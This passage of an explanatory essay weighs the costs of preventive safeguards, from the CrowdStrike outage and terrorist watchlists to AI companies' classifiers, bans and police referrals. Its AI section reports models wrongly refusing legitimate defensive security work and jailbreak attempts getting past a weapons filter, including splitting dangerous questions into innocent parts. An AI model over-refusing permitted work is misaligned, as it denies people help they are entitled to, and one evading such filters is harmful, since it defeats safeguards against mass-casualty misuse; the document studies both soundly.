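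If baggage screening caused 50 road deaths a quarter, it would have to stop the bombing of one airliner carrying 200 people every year just to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Airports can reduce such deaths without screening fewer bags. By the end of 2003, seven had put the machines behind the check-in counter, so passengers could hand over their bags and walk on. More accurate machines would also help, because the large scanners of the time wrongly signalled explosives in almost 30% of bags, which screeners then had to recheck.

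### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to Falcon crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, estimates the damage at billions of dollars.

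CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. It released new versions of the program in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files describing new patterns of attack, but did not release these in stages because they were urgent.

The crash began with a mismatch between two numbers, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024):

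1. In February 2024 a new version of Falcon added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which programs on a computer exchange data. Its definition listed 21 items of information to compare with each pattern, but the program supplied only 20.
2. Tests missed the mismatch because the test patterns accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never had to look for it. The patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers in March and April did the same.
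3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more patterns, one of which required a specific value for the 21st item. An automatic checker approved them because it assumed that Falcon would have all 21 items.
4. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read the 21st item from a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. It took ten days to get about 99% of the usual number back online.

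Falcon, the protective program, caused all of the damage itself. It had not misclassified anything harmless as an attack, and the attacks that the new patterns described were reasonable to look for.

### Why security software has such deep access

Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core part of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. An ordinary program that reads the wrong part of memory usually crashes without stopping other programs, but when code in the kernel fails, the whole computer stops.

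Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies accept this risk. A program running in the kernel can detect every file change and program launch, and can block them. It can load early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. It may also process heavy network traffic faster, and it is harder to switch off, even for an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account.

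Deep access also makes security software a valuable target. *Researcher Shares CrowdStrike Privilege Escalation Zero Day* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a researcher published a way to exploit CrowdStrike's software that could give hackers greater control over a computer.

### Many organisations, one safeguard

The 8.5 million computers affected were less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributes the disproportionate disruption to how many CrowdStrike customers run critical services.

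Suppose a city has 20 hospitals, and every security product has a 1% chance each year of a fault that shuts down the computers of every hospital using it for a day. If each hospital uses a different product, one of them shuts down about every five years, and the others can take its patients. If they all use the same product, the average number of shutdowns is the same, but all 20 happen on the same day, about once a century. Ambulances have nowhere to go, so the harm is much more than 20 times that of a single shutdown.

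Each hospital may still have good reason to choose the popular product, because it may stop more attacks than its rivals do. A hospital also has little reason to care how many of its neighbours use the same one. Forcing hospitals to use different products could leave some of them with worse protection. It would be better to let them share the best product but stagger its updates across hospitals.

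### What changed after the outage

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and stopped Falcon from reading past the end of the list. It also began sending pattern files to a small group of computers before the rest, and let customers choose when to install them. If the July file had gone to 1% of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company would probably have noticed within minutes, and the other computers would have received the new protection a little later.

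Microsoft also told the security companies in its partner programme that they must release all updates gradually. It developed a tool for remotely repairing computers that can't start, and CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* lists this tool among the changes Microsoft was making generally available.

The more ambitious change is to move security software out of the kernel, so that a faulty antivirus program could crash without stopping the computer. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private trial of a system that lets antivirus programs run like ordinary applications. *Microsoft cierra el kernel de Windows a los antivirus* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that Microsoft opened the system more widely in November 2026. But CrowdStrike warned in 2024 that Windows needed significant work before a strong security product could do without the kernel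 entirely. If Windows doesn't give security software as good a view of the system and as much protection against tampering as it has inside the kernel, the change will make crashes rarer but some attacks easier.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations suffered outages within a week in November 2026. The Associated Press reporters Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe the main ones:

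| Date | Organisation | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools | In part, a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A communications network, which grounded flights for over four hours | A malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Bank transfers | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | Music, App Store and support services | An internal update |
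| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | Security patching |

The timing led to speculation that a coordinated attack or AI had caused the outages. The government said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and Microsoft said that its own did not stem from AI. In a separate incident, attackers broke into an unclassified CIA system.

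The NSA's outage is the clearest example of harm from prevention. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and the authorities urged everyone to install the patches quickly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that the network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true, because organisations often install patches during planned maintenance.

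The other outages are weaker evidence of the dangers of urgent patching, because Microsoft did not say what its network fix was for and Apple's update may have had nothing to do with security. The outages still show that an ordinary change to a large system can cause as much disruption as an attack. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, sees them as evidence that company boards misjudge the return on investing in reliability.

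### Patching at once or testing first

An organisation can avoid faulty patches by testing each one before installing it, but attackers may get in during the testing. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reports that among exploited flaws with published, working attack code, attackers exploited 91% within 48 hours and the fastest took 35 minutes. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its figure excludes flaws that nobody exploited. Even so, a few days' delay can be dangerous. Attackers can also study what a patch changes to find the flaw it fixes. Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that Google has found hackers now use AI for this.

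Whether to test a security patch before installing it everywhere depends on how likely an attack is during the delay. Suppose a company receives a patch with a 2% chance of causing an outage that would cost $5 million. Installing it everywhere at once has an expected loss of $100,000. Three days of testing would catch nine out of ten faulty patches and reduce the expected loss from outages to $10,000, but a break-in during those three days would cost $20 million.

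If the chance of a break-in is 0.1% a day, waiting three days adds an expected loss of $60,000, which brings the total expected cost of testing first to $70,000, and testing first is better. If attackers are already using the flaw and the chance is 0.5% a day, waiting adds $300,000, and patching at once is better. The two policies have the same expected cost when the chance is 0.15% a day.

The company could also patch 5% of its computers immediately, wait four hours and then patch the rest. Suppose this too reveals nine out of ten faulty patches, and that an outage on 5% of the computers costs 5% as much. The expected losses are then:

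| Policy | Break-in chance of 0.1% a day | Break-in chance of 0.5% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything at once | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Test for three days, then patch | $70,000 | $310,000 |
| Patch 5%, wait four hours, patch the rest | $18,000 | $31,000 |

Patching in stages is by far the best policy in both cases. Patching everything at once is better only if the chance of a break-in exceeds about 2.6% a day, which might be true of a computer that anyone on the internet can reach while attackers are searching for the flaw.

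Waiting helps only if faults appear quickly. Falcon's did, but the defect in Microsoft's network fix stayed hidden for months, so waiting four hours or even three days probably wouldn't have revealed it. For faults like that, a company needs a quick way to undo the change and a way to work without the system in the meantime.

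## Correcting mistakes without a trial

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, needed nine years and a lawsuit to establish that the US government had put her on the No Fly List by mistake. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005 because an FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on a form. They let her go the same day, but after she flew to Malaysia, American officials refused her a visa to return. In 2014, a judge ordered the government to correct its records.

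Redress is a procedure that lets someone wrongly treated as a threat have the error corrected. A punitive regime relies mostly on trials for this, so a preventive regime needs a substitute.

### What a trial supplies

A prosecutor has to charge someone with a particular act at a particular time and disclose the evidence, including anything that helps the defence. The court can convict only if the evidence meets a set standard of proof. Its finding ends the matter, because the state generally can't try an acquitted person again for the same offence, and most convicted people know when their sentence will end.

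The charge matters most, because it gives the accused something to disprove. A man accused of planting a bomb in Leeds on 3 May can show that he was in Lisbon that day. An alibi is no use to him if officials instead believe that he may one day help with an attack.

Waiting doesn't clear a restrained suspect either. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a man is a plotter, so they electronically tag him and confine him to his home at night. If these restrictions would keep 95% of plotters quiet for two years, then two quiet years should lower the officials' estimate only to 49%. Had they left him free, and had half of all plotters revealed themselves within two years, the same good behaviour would have lowered it to 33%. The better a restraint works, the less its subject can prove by behaving well. Officials may even credit the restrictions for his good behaviour, and if he breaks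 his curfew, they have a new reason to restrain him.

The Supreme Court's 1966 ruling in the case of Johnnie Baxstrom led to a test of such predictions. New York moved 967 people it had held as criminally insane from high-security institutions to ordinary mental hospitals. The sociologists Steadman and Cocozza found that fewer than 3% had to go back within four years. Many of the patients were middle-aged, and hospital staff still supervised most of them, so the result doesn't show that they had always been harmless. But the state would not have had even this limited evidence if it had kept them in high-security institutions.

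### Who is on the American watchlist

The FBI's Threat Screening Center keeps the US terrorist watchlist. Other agencies nominate people, and the center accepts or rejects them. The usual standard is reasonable suspicion that someone is, has been, or intends to be involved in terrorism. An American police officer needs about the same level of suspicion to stop a person in the street, and more to make an arrest.

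GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) describes how the consequences vary. People on the No Fly List, who must also pose a threat of violence, can't board any flight to, from or over the United States. "Selectees" can fly after a more thorough search, sometimes with an air marshal on board. Other listed people may have trouble at the border or when they apply for citizenship. One group doesn't meet the reasonable suspicion standard but has some connection with a suspect. Its members can lose benefits such as faster airport screening.

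The government doesn't publish the size of the list. Halliday and Hanna (2021), in *Case Summary*, put it at more than a million names, and The Washington Times (2026) cites a CBS News figure of about 2 million for late 2023. Nearly all the people on it are foreigners. Court papers from 2017 counted about 4,600 American citizens and permanent residents among 1.2 million people.

The list has probably grown since the government designated Mexican cartels as terrorist organisations. Giaritelli (2026), in *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026*, reports a projection of 12,292 border encounters with known or suspected terrorists this year and attributes the increase to the designations. The increase is therefore not evidence that more people are planning attacks.

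### How errors arise and who can fix them

Some people are mistaken for someone on the list because they share a name or birth date. Others are on it because their details were wrongly added to a suspect's record, because the evidence against them was wrong, or because nobody removed them once the reason for listing them had gone. In 2009 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had been late in removing people in 72% of the closed cases checked. The FBI had also failed to list suspects who should have been on the list in 15% of the investigations reviewed.

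A traveller who keeps running into trouble can complain to the Department of Homeland Security. Americans sent it roughly 20,000 complaints between December 2021 and September 2023, and GAO found that only 289 had anything to do with the watchlist. Most of the rest had other causes, such as random searches. The 289 ended as follows:

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| No change | 171 |
| Removed from the list | 88 |
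| Never on it, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 |
| Moved to a less restrictive part | 9 |

Of these people, 268 were on the list, and officials removed or downgraded 97 of them, or 36%. This high correction rate can't be taken as the error rate of the whole list, because innocent people are probably more likely to complain, and some of those removed may have belonged on the list until their circumstances changed. On the other hand, "no change" means only that the agencies upheld their own decisions. Just Security, a law and policy website, notes that the records contain "derogatory information", and argues that adding information in a person's favour would encourage more care.

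Most complaints end with a letter that neither confirms nor denies that the person was listed. But after a judge in Oregon ruled in 2014 that the old procedure was unconstitutional, the government agreed to tell Americans who are refused boarding whether they are on the No Fly List and, where possible, why. They can then submit evidence, and the head of the TSA makes the final decision. Nine people asked for this information in the period GAO studied. One was moved off the No Fly List to a less restrictive part of the watchlist, and the other eight were still waiting when the period ended.

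### Elhady and Fikre

In reviewing a procedure like this, American courts consider whether the government took away a liberty that the constitution protects and, if so, whether the procedure was fair enough. In *Elhady v. Kable*, 23 American citizens who believed they were on the watchlist complained of long delays and searches at airports and borders. A district judge ruled in 2019 that they had no adequate way to challenge their status, according to Lawfare.

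In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), the Fourth Circuit reversed this decision on the first question. It held that the plaintiffs had not shown any loss of a protected liberty, since the government has latitude to regulate travel and guard the border. Two other federal appeals courts had already upheld the watchlist.

The judges had a reasonable point about a single delay, which is a minor inconvenience for most travellers. But a watchlist delays the same people on every trip. Under the ruling, a preventive measure can also go untested for fairness as long as each separate use of it is mild.

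The U.S. Supreme Court's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) concerned a much heavier burden, being placed on the No Fly List. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, says that FBI agents told him during a trip to Sudan that he was on the list, and offered to help get him off it if he would inform on members of his mosque in Oregon. He refused, and spent years abroad. The government took him off the list in 2016, during his lawsuit, and asked the courts to dismiss the case, arguing that there was nothing left to decide.

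All nine justices rejected that request. An official had declared that the government would not put Fikre back on the list based on "currently available information". *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward* (Howe, 2024) reports Justice Gorsuch's reply that the government had to show that its conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. The declaration didn't cover what would happen if Fikre did the same things again, such as attending the same mosque.

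The justices did not decide whether the listing had been lawful, and The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case* reports that Gorsuch called even this judgment provisional. Still, the ruling means agencies can no longer avoid scrutiny simply by taking anyone who sues off the list and keeping the reasons secret. Fikre wanted an end to the matter, which an acquitted defendant gets automatically.

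### British control orders and their successors

Britain has restrained far fewer people, but much more severely. After the 2001 attacks it imprisoned foreign terrorism suspects whom it could neither try nor deport. Its highest court ruled against this in December 2004, and Parliament replaced imprisonment with control orders, which also applied to British citizens. The Home Secretary could impose a curfew and an electronic tag, restrict visitors and internet use, and make the suspect live in another town. The government used the orders on 52 people, seven of whom absconded, and abolished the system in 2011.

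Terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs) took their place. They are somewhat milder, but Parliament has repeatedly changed how sure the Home Secretary must be that a person has been involved in terrorism, and how long the restrictions can last:

| Period | Measure | Proof of involvement | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2011 | Control order | Reasonable suspicion | One year, renewable without limit |
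| 2011–2015 | TPIM | Reasonable belief | Two years |
| 2015–2021 | TPIM | More likely than not | Two years |
| Since 2021 | TPIM | Reasonable belief | Five years |

Even the strictest version of the test required much less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Home Secretary needs evidence of new terrorist activity to restrain someone again after the time limit.

Very few people are subject to TPIMs. Hansard's *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures* (2025) records three notices in force at the end of February 2025, and UK Parliament's *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (1 September 2025 to 30 November 2025)* (2026) records two at the end of November.

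Official reviewers gave the system mixed reports. Lord Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor, concluded in 2011 that control orders hindered prosecution, because a suspect who knows that MI5 is watching stops doing things that could help convict him. David Anderson, who later reviewed the bulk surveillance powers, thought some of the allegations against TPIM subjects were extremely serious, but he recommended the higher standard of proof that Parliament adopted in 2015. Parliament lowered the standard again in 2021, although a later reviewer, Jonathan Hall, saw no good case for doing so.

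A TPIM subject gets a court review without having to sue, unlike an American on the watchlist. Except in urgent cases, the Home Secretary needs a High Court judge's permission before imposing a notice, and a judge then reviews the notice at a full hearing. However, much of the evidence is secret.

### Disclosure and its dangers

Governments have a serious argument for secrecy. If a suspect learns what the police know, he may work out which friend informed on him or which phone they tapped. He can then change his habits, destroy evidence or warn his accomplices. The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026) gives this reason for saying little about certain techniques.

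Making an exception for innocent people is also difficult, because if officials told every harmless applicant that he was not on the watchlist, anyone who got no answer would know that he was. A terrorist group could have ten members apply and send the one who was cleared to carry out an attack. AI companies face a similar problem when they ban a user, since a full explanation may teach others how to avoid detection.

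The argument is much weaker when the person already knows that the authorities suspect him, as a man does if he has been refused boarding or is wearing an electronic tag. Telling him whether he is on the list reveals little more, though telling him why might reveal a great deal.

Britain tries to let accusations be challenged without exposing their sources. Special advocates are security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and challenge it on the suspect's behalf, at hearings that he and his own lawyers can't attend. They can point out that a witness is unreliable or that two reports contradict each other. But once they have seen the evidence, they need the court's permission to discuss the case with him. If the file places him at a meeting in Birmingham, the advocate can't ask him where he was that day without permission.

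In 2009 the highest court therefore ruled that people under control orders must know enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions. A summary can often provide this without revealing the informant. For example, a suspect who is told that he attended a training camp in Pakistan in August 2007 can try to disprove it, but an allegation that he "associates with extremists" is too vague to help him.

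Sometimes even a summary would identify the source, for example if only three people were at the meeting it describes. The government then has to drop the allegation or the restraint. After the ruling, it revoked some control orders rather than disclose more, although some of the people subject to them may have been dangerous. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, reluctantly followed a European ruling that he feared might destroy the control order system. The system survived, and TPIMs still operate under much the same rule.

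### Ashworth and Zedner's limits

Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept in *Preventive Justice* (2014) that the state has a duty to protect people from harm. They want principles to restrain how it uses coercion to do so, just as principles restrain punishment. Five matter most here:

- **Necessity:** the danger is serious, and the state needs coercion to deal with it.
- **Least restrictive means:** no milder measure would be enough.
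- **Proportionality:** the burden on the person is not excessive compared with the danger.
- **Fair procedure:** the person can contest the case before an independent judge.
- **Time limits:** the restraint ends on a set date unless the state justifies it again.

TPIMs meet the necessity requirement better than the watchlist does. The Home Secretary has to consult the police about whether a prosecution is possible, and the tiny number of notices suggests that ministers don't use them casually. The watchlist has perhaps 2 million people on it, some of whom nobody reasonably suspects, so it is much harder to argue that each entry is necessary.

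The watchlist leaves more room for milder measures than early control orders did, because it has several levels. For anyone on the No Fly List, one can ask why a thorough search and an air marshal wouldn't be enough. Some early control orders kept people at home for 18 hours a day, until the courts ruled in 2007 that this deprived them of their liberty.

Watchlisting is proportionate when a traveller loses 20 minutes to extra airport screening, but not when it leaves an American stranded abroad, a burden that may be closer to exile. A Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measure (TPIM) is always severe, so it is proportionate only if the danger is grave and the evidence good. The lower standard of proof in force since 2021 is therefore hard to defend.

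The largest difference is in procedure. A TPIM subject gets a judge, an advocate and a summary of the case, while a listed American usually gets a form letter. This is partly because so many Americans are listed. A five-day hearing for each of the 4,600 on the list in 2017 would have taken 23,000 court days, a year's work for more than 100 judges. But the government could first offer hearings to people on the No Fly List, which is much smaller and has the harshest effects.

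Watchlist entries have no set expiry date, although officials do review Americans' records. Control orders had annual limits, but these meant little because the Home Secretary could keep renewing the orders. The firm limit on TPIMs is fairer, and it also lets officials find out what a person does when unrestrained. However, they may have to release someone they still consider dangerous. Allowing renewal only on strong new evidence reduces that risk, but a patient plotter could wait for the restrictions to end before acting.

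### Who can see, publish and order

Since the affected person can't see the whole file, somebody else has to check it. How useful that check is depends on whether the reviewer can see the secret file, publish what it contains, and order a change.

| Body | Sees the secret file | Publishes | Orders a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Yes | Yes, without details that agencies consider sensitive | No |
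| PCLOB | Yes | Yes, without classified details | No |
| Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation | Yes | Yes, in reports to Parliament | No |
| Head of the TSA, in No Fly appeals | Yes | No | Yes |
| US federal courts | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, if someone sues |
| UK High Court, in TPIM cases | Yes | Yes, apart from a secret part of the judgment | Yes |

Public reports can still achieve a good deal. According to Nextgov/FCW, PCLOB's access to classified data played a major role in exposing Section 702 violations, and Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records the year after the board found little value in it. But a government can ignore a report. When Hall's review of the terrorism laws appeared in April 2026, the Home Office promised only to consider his recommendations and respond (*Report of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation*, 2026). A government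 can also weaken the reviewer, as happened when PCLOB lost all but one of its members.

Agencies also influence what reviewers can publish. A later GAO report on how police handle encounters with listed people left out the encounter figures that the FBI considered sensitive. The report recommended that the FBI find out how consistently local police report such encounters, but without those figures readers couldn't judge how large the problem was.

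Of the bodies in the table, only the High Court has all three powers and is independent of the agencies, but it deals with only a few people. American courts can order changes for many more people, but someone who doesn't know he is on a list has no reason to sue.

The United States could cover part of this gap without giving everyone a hearing. Judges with access to the files, assisted by special advocates, could examine 400 randomly chosen entries for Americans and order the removal of any that didn't meet the standard. If each entry took two days, the review would occupy about four judges for a year. The results would also provide an estimate of the share of unjustified entries, accurate to within about five percentage points. Complaints can't provide that estimate because the people who complain are not a random sample. The judges would check only whether officials had enough evidence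 to list someone.

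## Preventing catastrophic misuse of AI

AI companies also keep lists of banned accounts belonging to people they consider dangerous, and no judge reviews the bans unless someone sues. The bans are partly meant to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as a chatbot helping someone make a virus that starts a pandemic. No such attack has happened, so the companies have no past cases to learn from. They also can't rely on punishment if Bostrom is right that some future technology could let a few determined people devastate civilization.

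### Six layers of defence

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Many also run separate programs, called classifiers, which scan the conversation and stop it if it turns to a topic such as growing a deadly pathogen. Some allow more uses of their models to customers who verify their identity. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI began loosening restrictions on its models' hacking skills for verified security professionals.

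OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens to users who seem to be planning violence. Automated systems flag the account, and trained staff read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the case, refer it for deeper investigation or ban the user, and the company notifies the police if it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal a ban.

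Finally, a developer can withhold a model from general release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

A false positive costs very different amounts at each layer:

| Layer | What a harmless user loses | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | A minute spent rephrasing the question | Usually nobody |
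| Filter on a dangerous topic | An answer, perhaps in the middle of a project | The user's employer |
| Identity check | Time and privacy, or all access if the check fails | Small laboratories, which are harder to verify |
| Account ban | A working tool and perhaps saved work | Colleagues and clients |
| Report to police | Possibly their liberty | Their family, and the police |
| Withheld release | The use of the model | Anyone the model would have helped, including defenders |

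An AI company bears little of the harm when its safeguards block legitimate work. It loses some revenue if it annoys customers, but it doesn't have to compensate a biologist who gives up on an experiment.

### Harmless work that filters block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested a filter that Anthropic had built to stop questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons. In an automated test, the filter cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and required about 24% more computing power. An earlier version was harder to trick but refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a design that uses much less computing power and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

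A wrongful refusal rate of 0.05% can be much higher for some users, because it is an average over everyone, including people asking for recipes. If 1% of conversations concerned biology and all the wrongful refusals fell on those, one in 20 biology conversations would be wrongly refused. The average could even improve while biologists became worse off, because more people started asking for recipes.

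Wrongful refusal rates are much higher in tests that use only sensitive questions. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark from the company Scale AI, pairs 500 dangerous requests about weapons, terrorism and crime with harmless versions of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 out of 100 for risky answers and 22 out of 100 for refusing harmless questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 for risky answers and 1.4 for wrongful refusals. Newer models have replaced both, but these scores show the same trade-off that airport screeners and banks face.

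In computer security, attackers and defenders often need the same information. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests from a student competition in which teams defend a network. Models refused requests containing words like "exploit" 2.7 times as often as equivalent requests without such words. They refused about 44% of requests for help making a system more secure and 34% of requests for help analysing malicious software. Telling the model that the work was authorised made refusals more common. This is understandable, since an attacker can also claim to have permission, and it is a good argument for identity checks. However, students in a competition may phrase requests differently from professionals, so these percentages may not hold for a hospital's security team.

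### A million users for 99 plotters

Suppose a billion people use an AI service and 100 of them are plotting mass murder. The company's system flags 99% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 plotters and about a million harmless people, so about one in every 10,000 people flagged is a plotter.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the company does next. If it only refuses to answer a question, a million people lose a minute each, which comes to about two years of human time. Stopping 99 potential mass murderers would be worth far more, provided they couldn't get the answer elsewhere. Banning all these users would deprive a million people of a tool that many need for work, and reporting them all would swamp the police.

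Companies therefore have people review flagged accounts before penalising anyone. At ten minutes per case, about 95 reviewers could check the million accounts in a year, which a large company can afford. But if they recognised 90% of the plotters and wrongly suspected only 1% of the harmless users, they would pass on 89 plotters and 10,000 harmless users, so plotters would still make up less than 1% of the people they passed on. The reviewers also read the same chats as the software, so they may repeat its mistakes, such as flagging a novelist who writes convincingly about a massacre.

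### Testing with planted requests

An AI company can test a filter properly because the filter screens requests and testers can write dangerous ones, whereas a counterterrorism agency has no supply of plotters to test its screening on. If the company plants 1,000 varied requests for help with a pathogen and the filter stops them all, the company can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that the filter's miss rate is below 0.3%. It can also have biologists read a random sample of blocked conversations to see how many were harmless.

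The result holds only for requests like the ones the testers thought of. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack its filter, and within a week four of 339 participants got past all eight levels of the test. Real attackers will also keep trying, and may split a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts. The tests therefore have to continue while the filter is in use, but they give a company some evidence of how well its filter works, which the designers of the American airport behaviour programme never had.

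The evidence on filters for images of child sexual abuse is even better, because the images are common and a reviewer can usually tell from the image whether the software was right. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new filter would flag 48% fewer images than the old one while finding about as many abusive ones, which would roughly double the share of flagged images that are abusive. At one company that tried the new filter, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags.

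None of this works for judging intentions. A tester can write a chat about shooting classmates, but the same words could come from a future killer, a frightened teenager or a screenwriter, and the correct answer depends on facts outside the chat. Companies that move from blocking requests to judging people face the same problem as the agencies that searched for terrorists.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

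On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that eight victims were killed and 27 wounded. The case is the clearest test so far of when an AI company should call the police, although it was not catastrophic misuse.

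O'Leary (2026), a vice president of OpenAI, told Canada's AI minister in a letter on 26 February that an automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and that staff had reviewed it and closed it for breaking the rules. They did not tell the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The company has also said that it considered alerting the police (Associated Press, 2026). In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (WFTV).

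The parents of a girl badly wounded in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting sued OpenAI in March. Families of seven victims filed suits in California in April, and 30 people who had been at the school, including pupils and teachers, sued on 2 September. British Columbia sued on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

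The plaintiffs allege much more than OpenAI admits. They claim that its safety team considered Van Rootselaar a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that company leaders overruled the team. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the September suits also allege that the global affairs department under Chris Lehane made that decision in order to protect the company's image, with Altman's approval. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. The denial Bond quotes addresses who made the decision and why, but not whether the safety team had recommended a referral.

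No court has tested any of these allegations. OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss many of the claims, arguing that they belong in Canada, where most of the witnesses are. The conversations that led to the ban are still secret. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company refused the province's request for them. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI and the investigation can tell whether the staff misjudged an obvious threat or made a reasonable decision about an ambiguous one.

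### Would a call have helped?

British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but it is hard to say how likely. The RCMP said after the shooting that officers had already visited the home over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A report about violent chats might have made them keep the guns, or it might have led only to another visit. The chats must have been quite alarming for OpenAI to close the account, so a call would probably have been worth making, but it is much less certain that it would have saved eight lives.

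The requirement that a threat be imminent was part of the problem. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so if OpenAI's reviewers thought in June that no attack was about to happen, they were right. A rule that requires imminence will miss dangerous people who don't plan to act soon. Dropping the requirement would catch more of them, but also many others who talk about violence for a while and then stop.

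The ban may also have made Van Rootselaar harder to watch. OpenAI's systems monitored her account while she used it, but after the ban she continued with another account that the company had not linked to her. Banning a dangerous person from a service protects others only if the service is essential to the attack. Because a shooter does not need a chatbot, a ban without a referral does very little to prevent a shooting.

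### Over 200 referrals

O'Leary's letter promised to refer more cases. OpenAI had loosened its criteria several months earlier, so that it would consider a referral even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. This change seems to have come after the ban on Van Rootselaar's account but before the shooting. OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria, but looser criteria help with old cases only if the company reviews accounts it has already closed.

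On 30 October 2026, in the post *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) points out that this reveals little. OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell how much its practice has changed, and it did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests. It will publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not promised to include these numbers.

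At that pace OpenAI would refer about 800 people a year. If eight of them would otherwise have killed someone, the precision would be 1%, about a hundred times that of the imaginary filter for a billion users. The police would still visit the other 792. Some of them may have made criminal threats or needed urgent help, so a visit wouldn't always be a mistake.

To support its claim that its referrals are disrupting violent plots, OpenAI linked to a news report about a Brazilian farmer. According to Rijo, the authorities accused the farmer, aged 36, of using ChatGPT for two months to talk about killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. He spent 54 days in detention and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty, and objects that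 OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, a man lost almost eight weeks of freedom to a false positive. The chatbot's missing replies matter in either case, because a chatbot that encourages a fantasy can lead a user to say things he would not have said alone. A company that reports a user should hand over both sides of the conversation, even if that makes its product look bad.

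### The pressure to report more

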